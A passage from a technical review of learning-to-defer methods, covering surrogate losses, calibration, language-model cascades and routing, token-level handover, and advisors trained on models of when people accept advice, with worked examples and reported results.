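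Joint training helped more when some mistakes were treated as worse than others. The larger directly trained systems had been tied on CAMELYON16, but they differed by up to 10% when the researchers counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm.

The gain came from a region that contained only 10% of the images but more than 68% of the pathologists' mistakes. The model trained in sequence was wrong on 29% of that region, and the jointly trained one was never wrong there. The jointly trained model made more mistakes on images that the pathologists almost always got right, but its net effect was still a 2% reduction in loss. A tenth of 127 images is about 13, so the improvement in that region comes from about four images.

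### The "defer" output

Developers want to minimise the number of wrong final decisions. Like realised payoff, that number changes in jumps, and minimising it directly is computationally intractable even in simple settings. Developers therefore train on a smoother *surrogate* loss, such as Wilder and colleagues' blended loss, and they need some assurance that minimising the surrogate also minimises wrong decisions.

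Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a surrogate with this property that requires little change to an ordinary classifier. A classifier for ten categories has ten outputs. They add an eleventh, which means "defer", and the network spreads its probability over all eleven. If "defer" gets at least as much probability as every category, the case goes to the person. Otherwise the model gives the most probable category. The loss on each case is

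−log p(correct label) − log p(defer), if the person was right

−log p(correct label), if the person was wrong

Suppose the network gives 0.6 to the correct label and 0.2 to "defer". If the person was wrong, the loss is −log 0.6 = 0.51. If the person was right, the loss also includes −log 0.2 = 1.61, for a total of 2.12. The larger loss doesn't mean that the network did worse, because on a case the person gets right the loss can't fall below 1.39, which it reaches when the correct label and "defer" each have a probability of 0.5. The added term trains the network to give "defer" more probability on the kinds of case where the person tends to be right. The loss uses only whether the person's answer was correct, not the answer itself.

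To see why this leads to good decisions, take a group of similar cases in which each label y is correct with probability η(y) and the person is right with probability a. Averaged over the group, the loss puts a weight of η(y) on each label and a on "defer". The weights add up to 1 + a, and the lowest average loss comes from matching the outputs to them:

p(y) = η(y) / (1 + a)  and  p(defer) = a / (1 + a)

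The outputs for "defer" and the best label have the same denominator, so "defer" is larger exactly when a, the probability that the person is right, exceeds η, the probability that the label is right. With two labels at 0.7 and 0.3 and a person who is right 80% of the time, the outputs are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44, so the system defers. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this rule minimises the team's mistakes.

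This property is called *consistency*. It assumes a network that can represent any pattern and has unlimited data, so it can't be used to predict which mistakes a small network will make. Theorists therefore also look for a second guarantee, that minimising the loss will find a classifier and deferral rule that together make no mistakes if the chosen type of model contains such a pair. The 2020 loss lacks this guarantee. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* that a single loss can have both, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) addresses the same problem for systems with several experts.

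For small models, Mozannar and Sontag added a weight, α, on the −log p(correct label) term for cases the person gets right. At α = 0.5, the loss of 2.12 in the example above becomes 1.87, and at α = 0 the model isn't trained to predict the labels of those cases. They tested linear models on 200 artificial tasks with two groups of points, one of which the expert handled as well as possible. With α = 0, the team was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than a team built by training two separate models in sequence, one to predict the answer and the other to predict whether the expert would be right. At the higher values of α they tried, the advantage disappeared, because a linear model could not both fit every label and adapt to the expert.

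On CIFAR-10 photographs, they used a deliberately weakened network and a simulated expert who was always right on some classes and guessed on the others. Their loss beat the sequential method by about one percentage point on average. With only 2,000 training images, the gap was almost eight points (70.1% against 62.3%). They attribute this to the sequential method having to train two networks. Charusaie and colleagues found the opposite when expert answers were scarce, whereas here every image had an expert answer.

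Another experiment used real human errors. CIFAR10H records how about 50 online workers labelled each of 10,000 photographs, and the researchers drew each simulated answer from those records. They used the human answers for half of the photographs to train a model of when people err, and then filled in the missing answers for the 50,000 training images. The results were:

| | Final decisions right | Photographs the model kept |
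|---|---|---|
| Simulated person alone | 95.2% | 0% |
| Sequential method | 95.1% | 79% |
| "Defer" output | 96.3% | 52% |

The system with the "defer" output was more accurate than the sequential system, but it sent the person 48% of the photographs instead of 21%. This loss didn't penalize human effort, so the comparison doesn't settle which system is better. With a penalty of more than about 0.045 of a correct answer per deferral, the sequential system would score higher.

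A more accurate team can treat people less fairly. In a test on 24,783 tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone, 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups, and 0.45 for the combined system trained with the sequential method. Mozannar and Sontag's own loss did not significantly reduce the combined system's gap. Madras and colleagues added a penalty for such gaps to the system loss, and their model offset a biased decision-maker by deferring at different rates for different groups.

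### How the loss can weaken the classifier

The "defer" output makes the right comparison in theory, but its probabilities are hard to interpret. By the formulas above, the person's accuracy should equal p(defer) / (1 − p(defer)). In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) give the example of a classifier that can only guess between two labels and an expert who is always right. The correct outputs are ¼ for each label and ½ for "defer", which put the expert's accuracy at 100%. If the network is slightly overconfident and gives "defer" 0.6, the estimate becomes 150%. They fix this by treating each output as a separate yes-or-no question, which keeps each estimate between 0 and 1.

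*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) traces invalid estimates of the person's accuracy to a loss that treats "defer" as one more label. Only one label can be correct, so raising one label's probability lowers the others', but the person's accuracy doesn't trade off against them. The paper proves that any consistent loss that treats "defer" and the labels symmetrically has the same fault. Capping the estimate at 100% leaves it overconfident. The paper's proposed loss spreads probability over the labels as usual and estimates the person's accuracy separately, so it stays consistent and produces valid estimates.

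A penalty for deferral causes a different fault, *underfitting*, in which the classifier learns the task less well than it could. In the general form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, each output's weight is the highest penalty among the outputs minus its own penalty. Suppose the deferral penalty is 0.2 and the person is wrong on a case. Deferring has a total penalty of 1.2, a wrong label 1 and the correct label 0, so the weights are 0 for deferring, 0.2 for each wrong label and 1.2 for the correct one. With ten categories, the nine wrong labels have a combined weight of 1.8, more than the correct label's. With 100 categories, their combined weight is 19.8. The correct label still has the largest single weight, so the loss remains consistent, but a network with limited data has trouble telling the correct label apart from the rest.

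Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, identified this fault and avoided it by returning to sequential training. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, kept joint training but used a loss that remains consistent while using the model's own partly trained predictions to remove the weight on wrong labels.

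With several experts, the classifier can underfit even without a fee. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When More Experts Hurt* that the usual extension adds one "defer" output per expert, so the denominator 1 + a becomes 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. With ten experts who are each right 80% of the time, the denominator is 9. A label with a 90% chance of being correct then gets an output of 0.10 and a rival with a 10% chance gets 0.01, so the gap between them falls from 0.8 to 0.09.

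They showed this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with simulated experts who each knew five kinds of dog especially well. Each new expert added knowledge that the others lacked, so the best possible accuracy rose, but the accuracy of the trained system fell.

For each case, Liu and colleagues keep only the expert whom the model currently rates highest among those who were right. This brings the denominator close to its value with a single expert and avoids jumps in the loss, which gradient-based training can't handle. If they kept the highest-rated expert overall, the loss would jump whenever the top rating passed from an expert who was right on a case to one who was wrong. Liu and colleagues proved that their loss is consistent and can recover both the label probabilities and the experts' accuracies.

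### Adding the rule to a finished model

Developers can avoid underfitting by training the classifier in the ordinary way and then training a separate function to decide when to defer. In the method of Narasimhan and colleagues, this function defers when the classifier's chance of error exceeds the cost of using the expert. They reported good results on standard deferral benchmarks and on systems in which a small model passes cases to a larger one. Language models use deferral in a similar way.

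The simplest rule of this type needs only two cut-offs. Madras and colleagues took a finished model that scores each case from 0 to 1 and deferred the cases that scored between the cut-offs, which they chose by random search. When the decision-maker was accurate, this did about as well as training a network to defer. It could not adapt to the decision-maker who was unreliable about younger defendants, because it treats defendants with the same score alike, whatever their ages. A rule that also uses the defendant's record can adapt to that kind of unreliability.

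Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, derive such rules from two reweighted versions of the data. One makes the cases the model handles well more common, the other does the same for the expert, and both stay close to the real data. A case goes to the expert if it is sufficiently more common in the expert's version than in the model's. Depending on how they define the two versions, the result is either Chow's old rule of refusing below a fixed confidence or a rule that takes the expert's performance into account.

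The rule that decides which cases go to a person can be added after the model is trained, which suits a hospital that has bought a model it can't retrain. The model also stays as accurate as before when no person is available. But it can't specialise as it could if it were trained jointly with the rule, which matters most for small models.

### Learning from past decisions

All these methods need the correct answer for each training case. A lender's records don't contain one, because they show the interest rate each customer was offered and the profit that followed, but not the profit at any other rate. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) extended deferral to this kind of record.

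They start from a standard correction that gives more weight to rare decisions. Suppose a shop had 100 similar customers. Staff offered 20 of them a discount, and all 20 bought something. The other 80 got no discount and bought nothing. A new policy would offer the discount 60% of the time, three times as often as the staff did, so each of the 20 purchases counts three times. The estimate is 60 purchases, which is what the policy would achieve. With the deferral decision included, training maximises

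team reward = sum of d × (r − fee) + (1 − d) × r × π(a) / π₀(a)

Here r is the recorded reward, a is the action staff took, and d is the probability of sending the case to a person. The model would take the same action with probability π(a), and π₀(a) is the estimated probability that staff would take it. The model and d can be trained one after the other or together.

The correction depends on two strong assumptions. Staff must have had some chance of taking each action on each kind of case, since no weighting can recover the result of an action that nobody took. The records must also contain everything that influenced both the decision and its outcome. This second assumption conflicts with a common reason for deferring to people: they know things the records leave out. If a loan officer offered better rates to applicants who seemed trustworthy in person, the correction would attribute to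 the rate profits that came from the officer's judgement. Gao and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable when staff based their decisions on recorded information. In that case, people can beat the model only by making better use of the same records.

They tested the method on biomedical text that five online workers had labelled, and revealed only whether the chosen label was correct. These are the total rewards on the test passages, averaged over five random splits:

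| Fee per human decision | People alone | Model alone | Trained in sequence | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 231.5 | 250.3 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 231.3 | 237.5 |
| 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 231.0 | 239.7 |
| 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 | 230.3 |
| 0.5 | 100.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 | 231.2 |

Joint training beat both people alone and the model alone when the fee was 0.05 or 0.1. Its gain over the better of the two was about 4% at a fee of 0.1 and 1% at 0.05. The 1% gain is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 4.2 in the people's score. Training in sequence never scored noticeably higher than the model alone, even when the fee was zero and people were clearly better. The deferral rule that the researchers fitted afterwards evidently did not pick out the cases where people had the advantage.

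Gao and colleagues also adapted the method for cases on which staff always made the same choice. If an airline never offers twice the fare to passengers with short delays, its records can't show what such an offer would earn. For decisions with two options and two possible rewards, they assumed that the option nobody chose was the worse one. They proved that the resulting error is no larger than the loss from the staff's own consistent mistakes. But where staff were consistently wrong, the model learns the same mistake, and the deferral rule has no records from which to detect it.

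## How do language models learn when to pass a question on?

For a company that runs language models, the expert is often a larger model and the fee is the cost of computing. A large model answers more questions correctly than a small one, but it can cost many times as much per answer. A system that can identify the questions that need the large model, and send it only those, keeps most of the accuracy and avoids most of the cost.

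A *router* picks a model from the question alone. In a *cascade*, the small model always answers first, and a rule either returns that answer or sends the question on to a larger model. Routers avoid generating answers that are then discarded, but cascades can base the decision on the small model's answer and its probabilities. In *token-by-token handover*, two models each produce some of the tokens in a single answer. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model produces one after another.

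*I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) traces cascades to a 2001 method by Viola and Jones for speeding up object detection in images. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) reviews the early versions for language models. FrugalGPT chose which models to chain together and how confident each had to be to keep a question, AutoMix had models check their own answers, and Gupta and colleagues built a rule from the probabilities of single tokens. All three left the models unchanged and worked on the rule for when to pass a question on. One reason to do so, according to Soen and colleagues, is that retraining a large model can be prohibitively expensive.

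### Accuracy minus price

Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per question and a large one costs 20. The small model answers 60% of the questions, gets 90% of those right, and passes the rest to the large model. The large model gets 75% of the passed questions right, while the small model would have gotten only 45% of them right.

| | Questions right | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 72% | 1 |
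| Cascade | 84% | 9 |
| Large model alone | 85% | 20 |

The cascade costs 9 because every question goes through the small model and 40% also go through the large one. To compare the systems, a developer has to put a price on computing:

value of the system = share of questions right − μ × average cost

Here μ is the amount of accuracy the developer would give up to save one unit of cost. If a right answer is worth 100 units, μ is 0.01. The small model then scores 0.71, the cascade 0.75 and the large model 0.65. The cascade scores highest when a right answer is worth between about 67 and 1,100 units.

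Under the same formula, the best rule for a single question is to pass it on if the large model would raise the chance of a right answer by more than μ × 20, which is 20 percentage points here. If the second stage is a person who costs 60 units, the rise has to exceed 60 points.

This rule requires comparing the two models, but most cascades base the decision only on the small one. Like rejection learning, they can pass questions on to a second stage that is hardly better at answering them.

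### A threshold on the answer's probability

The simplest rule uses the probabilities that the small model assigned to the tokens in its answer. It averages the logarithms of these probabilities, so that long answers don't score badly just for being long, and passes the question on if the average is below a threshold. The rule needs no training, only a set of questions with known answers for choosing the threshold.

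Bouchard tested rules of this kind with eight models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7, on five sets of questions. For each of 500 budgets, he used half of the questions to choose the best models and thresholds and the other half to measure accuracy. On average, cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model within the budget.

The range includes scorers that he trained. One kind reads the question and the small model's answer and predicts whether the answer is right. Another predicts the benefit of passing the question on, meaning the difference in correctness between the next model and the current one. The table shows the gain over the best single model, in percentage points:

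| Questions | Untrained score from token probabilities | Scorer trained on correctness | Scorer trained on benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 5.7 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 8.2 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.0 | 4.7 | 7.3 |

Training on benefit did as well as training on correctness or better, which fits the rule above. Where it beat the untrained score, the margin was small, and on MMLU and SimpleQA the untrained score did better.

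Chains of three or more models rarely helped. Allowing extra models failed to improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. Bouchard's explanation uses a measure called *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. For two models, he proved that the accuracy gained over passing on the same number of questions at random, averaged over all possible numbers, is

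u(1 − u)(A − ½) − v(1 − v)(B − ½)

where u and v are the accuracies of the small and the large model. A is the AUROC of the small model's confidence for its own correctness, and B is the AUROC of that same confidence for the large model's correctness. With accuracies of 72% and 85% and an A of 0.8, the gain is 4.8 points if B is 0.6 but only 2.2 points if B is 0.8. The gain shrinks because the confidence is then partly a measure of how hard the question is for any model, and the cascade pays to send on questions that the large model also gets wrong.

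Bouchard checked this with simulated scores. When the scores had an AUROC of 0.9 and depended only on whether the current model was right, a third model added between 0.44 and 1.07 points on four of the five sets. When he mixed in as much shared difficulty as he could at the same AUROC, the third model's gain disappeared, and on MATH and SimpleQA, using the first model's score to pass questions on did worse than passing them on at random. He built the simulated scores from the true answers, so the simulation shows what a better score could achieve but not how to get one.

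### Training a confidence marker

A developer who can retrain the small model can teach it to produce a better score itself. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues did this with a method called Self-REF in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (2024). They ran the small model on the training questions, then added a new "confident" token to each right answer and a new "unconfident" token to each wrong one. They fine-tuned the model on these examples but left the text of the wrong answers out of the loss, so that the model learned to mark its mistakes without learning to repeat them. The confidence score is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the combined probability of both tokens.

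They used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters as the small model and the 70-billion version as the large one. The table shows the share of questions that had to go to the large model for the system to match its accuracy:

| Questions | Token probabilities, untrained model | Token probabilities, fine-tuned model | Confidence marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 100% | 90% | 39% |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 90% | 70% | 49% |
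| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90% | 70% | 65% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 100% | 80% | 40% |

At the prices in the example above, passing on 39% of the questions costs an average of 8.8 units per question, while passing on 90% costs 19, only slightly less than always using the large model. With Mistral-7B as the small model, the marker method needed to pass on 50% to 75% of the questions. The comparison favours the cascade, because the small model had been trained on the task and the large one had not. Chuang and colleagues chose this set-up because many developers can't afford to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model.

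The best-calibrated score was not always the best for a cascade. On MMLU, token probabilities from the fine-tuned model beat the marker on two of three calibration measures, but using them meant passing on more than twice as many questions. A threshold uses only the order of the scores, so scores that are far too high or low on average can still work well if they rank right answers above wrong ones.

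### Learning the rule from rewards

Reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely when they earn a reward, can train the model and the rule together. Li and Passonneau (2024), in *Joint Training for Selective Prediction*, applied it to grading students' written answers to science questions, with a person as the expert. A classifier grades each answer, and a second network, the deferral policy, decides whether to pass it to the person. The policy has nothing to learn from until the classifier produces grades. So the researchers trained the classifier first, then the policy, and then both at once on a loss that includes a reward:

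| | Keep the grade | Defer to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Grade is right | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Grade is wrong | 0 | 0.4 |

If a grade has probability p of being right, the average reward is 0.5p for keeping it and 0.1p + 0.4(1 − p) for deferring it. Deferring gives the higher reward when p is below one half, so the reward favors deferring only grades that are probably wrong. This may be why the system rarely deferred more than 10% of the answers.

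With a classifier designed for short answers, joint training raised the system's accuracy on every dataset compared with separate training. On undergraduates' answers about electricity, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 85.3% and deferrals rose from 7.8% to 8.2%. On schoolchildren's science answers, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.0%, but deferrals rose from 3.4% to 8.6%. Part of that gain comes from passing more answers to a person, since the researchers counted every deferred answer as right. The joint system was also better at deferring answers the classifier would have graded wrongly. By the paper's figures, these made up about 60% of its deferrals on these two datasets, compared with about 50% under separate training. Joint training changed the classifier's standalone accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.6 points across the four datasets.

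But the reward was hard to set, and Li and Passonneau tried hundreds of values. In one test, they gave a reward of w for deferring a wrong grade, 1 − w for keeping a right one, and nothing otherwise. Under this scheme, deferring a grade earns more on average when its chance of being right is below w, which is the same as Chow's rule. With BERT, a general-purpose language model, as the classifier, the deferral rate stayed low until w reached 0.95, then jumped from about 10% to nearly 90%.

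Reinforcement learning also works for models that write out their reasoning and can ask for outside help as they go. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) first trained a small model on examples of how to send a query and use the reply, then rewarded it for right answers, minus a penalty for the help it used. The model learned from the reward to alternate between reasoning on its own and sending queries, and the penalty mainly determined how much computing each query used.

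A high penalty for asking for help can backfire because training compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose three attempts reach the right answer without help and earn 1 each, and a fourth reaches it with help and earns 0.8. The fourth scores below the average of 0.95, so training makes it less likely, even though it was right. If the other three were lucky guesses, the model is learning not to ask for help on a question where it needed it.

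### Retraining the small model for its place in the cascade

Training a small classifier to predict and defer jointly focuses its capacity on the cases it keeps, and researchers have tried the same approach with the small language model in a cascade.

**Cascade-aware training.** Ordinary training applies log-loss to every token of every example. Wang, Augenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models*, leave out the tokens that both models get wrong:

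loss = −sum of k × log p(correct token)

Here p is the small model's probability, and k is 1 if either model ranks the correct token highest and 0 otherwise. Developers only need the large model's predictions, so the method works even if they can't modify that model.

The researchers tested it with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on more than 60 tasks. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it raised accuracy by about two points at a fixed computing budget. The paper's text reports 13% fewer calls to the large model at 87% accuracy, while a chart caption reports 50% less computing at 86% accuracy. Both could be right if the share of questions passed on fell from about 26% to 13%, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Gains on translation were smaller.

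The method raised the small model's standalone accuracy on translation and did not clearly reduce it on SuperGLUE. This makes sense because the loss drops only tokens that neither model can predict. It still trains the small model on tokens that only the large one gets right, which are the ones worth passing on. Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the gain comes from removing noisy training data, which would help a small model even without a cascade.

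**Gatekeeper.** Rabanser and colleagues do give up standalone accuracy. They start from a finished small model and continue training it on a loss with two parts:

loss = α × (log-loss on cases it gets right) + (1 − α) × (distance from an even spread on cases it gets wrong)

Suppose the model gives a wrong option 70% and the three others 10% each. The second part measures how far these probabilities are from 25% each, and training pushes them towards 25%. The correct option rises from 10%, but so do the two wrong options that started there, and by the same amount. The model therefore learns to be unsure rather than to answer correctly. It then has low confidence on such questions, and the cascade passes them on.

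They tested image classifiers, models that describe pictures, and Gemma language models, with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma passing questions to the 7-billion one. A low α gave the best deferral but consistently reduced standalone accuracy. The paper plots this loss but doesn't give a figure for it in the text. A high α kept accuracy close to that of the untuned model, or slightly above it, but improved deferral little. Simply instructing the model to answer "N" when uncertain did not reliably help.

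Gatekeeper scores deferral on a scale where 0 matches a cascade that passes questions on at random and 1 matches one that passes on exactly the small model's mistakes. On the science questions of the ARC benchmark, Gatekeeper's tuning multiplied the model's score by 7 on the easier set and by 10 on the harder one. Since no score can exceed 1, the untuned model scored at most 0.1 on the harder set, barely better than random.

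A higher score on this measure doesn't guarantee a better cascade, because both comparisons start from the tuned model's own accuracy. Suppose tuning lowers the small model's accuracy from 72% to 60% but makes its deferral ideal, and the large model is right 85% of the time. If the cascade can pass on 20% of the questions, it reaches 72.5%, while the untuned model would reach 74.6% by passing on questions at random. The tuned model does better only when the cascade can pass on more questions. Rabanser and colleagues say that a practical cascade has to balance the small model's accuracy with the quality of its deferral. They also list the single untuned baseline as a limitation.

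**Co-LLM.** Shen, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models*, extend the idea of a "defer" output from whole cases to single tokens. Their small model has an added output that gives the probability d of handing over the next token to an assistant model. Training maximises a blend:

p(next token) = (1 − d) × small model's probability + d × assistant's probability

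Suppose the small model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 and the assistant gives it 0.8. Raising d, the weight on the assistant's prediction, from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the blended probability from 0.17 to 0.73. Training favors a higher probability for the correct token, so the system learns where to hand over without anyone labelling those places. The loss doesn't penalize handovers, so developers control how often they happen after training by choosing how high d must be to trigger one.

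The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and used the untuned 70-billion version as its assistant:

| | GSM8K | MATH | BioASQ (biomedical questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 34.5 | 7.6 | 33.0 |
| 7B, Co-LLM training, assistant switched off | 33.0 | 6.4 | 32.2 |
| 70B, untuned | 13.5 | 2.1 | 30.8 |
| Both together | 45.0 | 15.1 | 36.5 |
| 70B, fine-tuned | 52.5 | 11.7 | 35.5 |

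The small model's standalone accuracy dropped by 0.8 to 1.5 points, while the team gained 3.5 to 10.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The drop is within the noise, since 1.5 points on GSM8K is three of the 200 test questions. On a fourth test, which measured how well models follow general instructions, the small model alone did slightly better than with ordinary training.

Models with different strengths gained the most from being combined. Llemma-34B, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 6.3 on MATH by itself and 24.5 with the fine-tuned small model. When asked for a³ × a² with a equal to 5, the small model alone answered 125 and Llemma alone gave no usable solution. Together they gave the correct answer, 3125, with Llemma producing about 40% of the tokens. Switching between models at random did worse than using the fine-tuned small model alone.

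A single bad token from the assistant can spoil everything after it, and the system could not undo a handover. In one failure, a recipe for a Georgian dish turned into an endless list of chopped herbs.

### New tasks and damaged inputs

Each of these rules depends on how confidence related to correctness on the questions the developer tested, and that relation can change with different questions. Chuang and colleagues trained their confidence marker on OpenbookQA and tested it on MMLU. With Llama as the small model, 70% of the questions had to go to the large, more expensive model, compared with about 40% when the marker was trained on MMLU itself. With Mistral, the share rose only from 70% to 75%. The paper describes the overall effect as slight, but Llama needed about three-quarters more calls to the large model.

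Thresholds are fragile too. Co-LLM needs a separate one for each task. Li and Passonneau chose a threshold on one part of their statistics dataset. On the test part, their system deferred every answer to the person, so it was always right but saved no work.

Damaged inputs may be worse, because a model can remain confident about text or images it misreads. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) tests Gatekeeper-trained cascades on corrupted inputs and describes the reliability of confidence-based rules on such inputs as largely unexplored.

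## How is an advisor trained on a model of when people accept advice?

To train an advisor for the team, developers have to predict which recommendations the person will follow. Bansal and colleagues derived these predictions from payoffs, assuming that a rational person accepts a recommendation when the model's confidence is above a threshold. Other researchers start from how people behave in experiments. Mahmood and colleagues build on a finding from several earlier studies that people take advice more often when they are less sure of their own answer.

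### Weighting cases by the person's confidence

In their acceptance model, the person first forms an answer and has some confidence C in it. The final decision follows a threshold τ:

final decision = the person's answer if C > τ, otherwise the model's answer

If developers know the threshold τ, they can give a weight of 0 to training cases where C is above τ, because nobody uses the model's answer there and its mistakes do no harm. All other cases get a weight of 1.

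Usually developers don't know the threshold, and it can differ between people or change from one moment to the next. Let F(C) be the probability that the threshold lies below C, so that the person keeps their own answer. The expected loss on a case is then

expected loss = F(C) × ℓ( h(x), y ) + (1 − F(C)) × ℓ( m(x), y )

The first term is the loss from the person's own answer. Changing the model can't affect it, so training can ignore it. What remains is ordinary training with a weight on each case:

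training loss = average of (1 − F(C)) × ℓ( m(x), y )

The weight is the probability that the person will use the advice. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, F(C) equals C and the weight is 1 − C. A case where the person is 90% confident gets a weight of 0.1, and one where they are 40% confident gets 0.6, so a mistake on the second case counts six times as much.

With these weights, training would choose model B in the 100-case example from the start of this report. Suppose the person is 90% confident on the easy cases and 40% confident on the hard ones. Model A makes 5 mistakes on easy cases and 20 on hard ones, while model B makes 20 and 10. A makes fewer mistakes in total (25 against 30), but its weighted total is 12.5 and B's is 8.

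The weight does not depend on the person's accuracy. If someone is confident and wrong, they will ignore the model's correction, so there is no training benefit to getting that case right. Deferral methods treat the same case differently because the system assigns the cases and can keep this one from the person.

### Tests on simulated admissions

Mahmood and colleagues first tested the weights on 100,000 invented college applicants, each with a school grade average and a test score. Three-quarters belonged to a privileged group, for whom test scores predicted admission better than grades did, while grades were the better predictor for the rest. The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, with a limit on the depth of each tree. The simulated admissions officers were right on 90% of privileged applicants and 60% of underprivileged ones, and their confidence was within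 10 percentage points of those rates.

The researchers drew the officers' thresholds from five distributions and trained a model with the matching weights for each. With two possible answers, confidence can't fall below 0.5, so they rescaled the distributions to run from 0.5 to 1. The formula gives these weights at each group's average confidence:

| Thresholds | Weight of a privileged applicant | Weight of an underprivileged applicant |
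|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Mostly low | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Mostly in the middle | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Mostly very low or very high | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Always 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

For every distribution, the model with the matching weights improved team accuracy the most over a standard model. Models with the wrong weights also beat the standard model in most cases, except when the true thresholds were mostly very low or very high. The weights in the table probably explain this exception. There are three privileged applicants for every underprivileged one, so the weights for those thresholds still give the privileged group the larger total, as in ordinary training. All the other weightings give the underprivileged group the larger total, which is the wrong priority for these officers. The simple weight 1 − C did reasonably well in many cases, and the researchers used it in most of their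 later tests.

They then varied how much the officers' skills overlapped with the standard model's. The standard model was better on privileged applicants because its training data included more of them. The weights helped most when the officers were also better on that group. When the officers were better on underprivileged applicants, the standard model was already strong where they were weak, and the weighted model ended up similar to it. A developer can therefore expect little benefit from this method if people and an ordinary model already fail on different cases.

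A third test compared confidence with accuracy as the basis for the weights. Some simulated officers were overconfident about underprivileged applicants, underconfident about privileged ones, or both. A model weighted by 1 minus the officer's accuracy concentrated on the underprivileged applicants even when overconfident officers ignored its advice about them. The confidence-weighted model did better, especially when confidence was a poor guide to accuracy.

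The simulated officers followed the same threshold rule that the researchers used to derive the weights. The tests therefore show that the method tolerates wrong guesses about the threshold values, but they don't show whether real people follow such a rule.

### The experiment with people

Mahmood and colleagues had online workers sort photographs into five dog breeds and five kinds of object (churches, garbage trucks, gas pumps, golf balls and parachutes).

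The training weights required an estimate of how confident people would be in labelling each photograph. In a pilot study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, workers labelled 500 of the 9,446 training photographs without help, giving about nine labels per photograph. The researchers used the share of workers who chose the most common label to estimate confidence. They then trained a network to predict this share for the other photographs and set each weight to 1 minus the prediction. The share is an imperfect measure of confidence because people can agree on a wrong answer. It also describes an average person, so every worker in the main experiment got the same model.

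They stopped training at a target accuracy of 65%, close to the workers' own accuracy in the pilot. On the full set of test photographs, the standard model reached 69%, and the confidence-weighted model, which they call complementary, reached 65%.

In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of the two models. Each worker classified 18 photographs with its advice, for a base payment of $1.20. Workers who got more than 70% right also earned 5 cents for each correct answer. After the researchers excluded people who failed either of two attention checks, 130 remained, with 2,340 classifications. The table shows the share of correct answers:

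| Photographs | People alone | Standard model alone | Complementary model alone | People with standard model | People with complementary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| High predicted confidence | 72% | 85% | 64% | 81% | 85% |
| Low predicted confidence | 47% | 61% | 70% | 57% | 65% |
| All | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

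People reached 75% with the complementary model and 68% with the standard one, a statistically significant difference, although the complementary model was six points less accurate on its own. By these figures, the team with the complementary model also did better than either the person or the model alone, but this comparison is looser because the figures for people alone come from the pilot, which used other photographs. The team's 75% is only two points above the standard model's accuracy on its own.

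Most of the gain came from dogs, as the method predicts. On dogs, the complementary model was ten points more accurate than the standard one, and the teams using it were nine points more accurate. On objects, the complementary model was 23 points less accurate, but the teams using it were four points more accurate. The acceptance model can't easily explain the teams' gain on objects. If people ignored advice on objects, the two groups should have tied, and if they followed some of it, the group with the less accurate model should have done worse.

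Mahmood and colleagues suggest that some photographs of objects are hard to recognise, and that the complementary model helped with those. But the same four-point gain appears when they split the photographs by predicted confidence instead of by class. The two groups of workers may have differed in skill or care. If so, the model's contribution to the gain on dogs could be closer to five points than nine. The paper's results table also marks the gain on objects as highly significant, while the text calls it insignificant.

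### When contradicting people costs trust

The threshold rule assumes that people's willingness to take advice doesn't depend on the model. If it does, a model that is wrong on a quarter or more of the cases people find easy could also lead them to ignore its advice on the hard ones. Amin and colleagues include this effect in the training objective.

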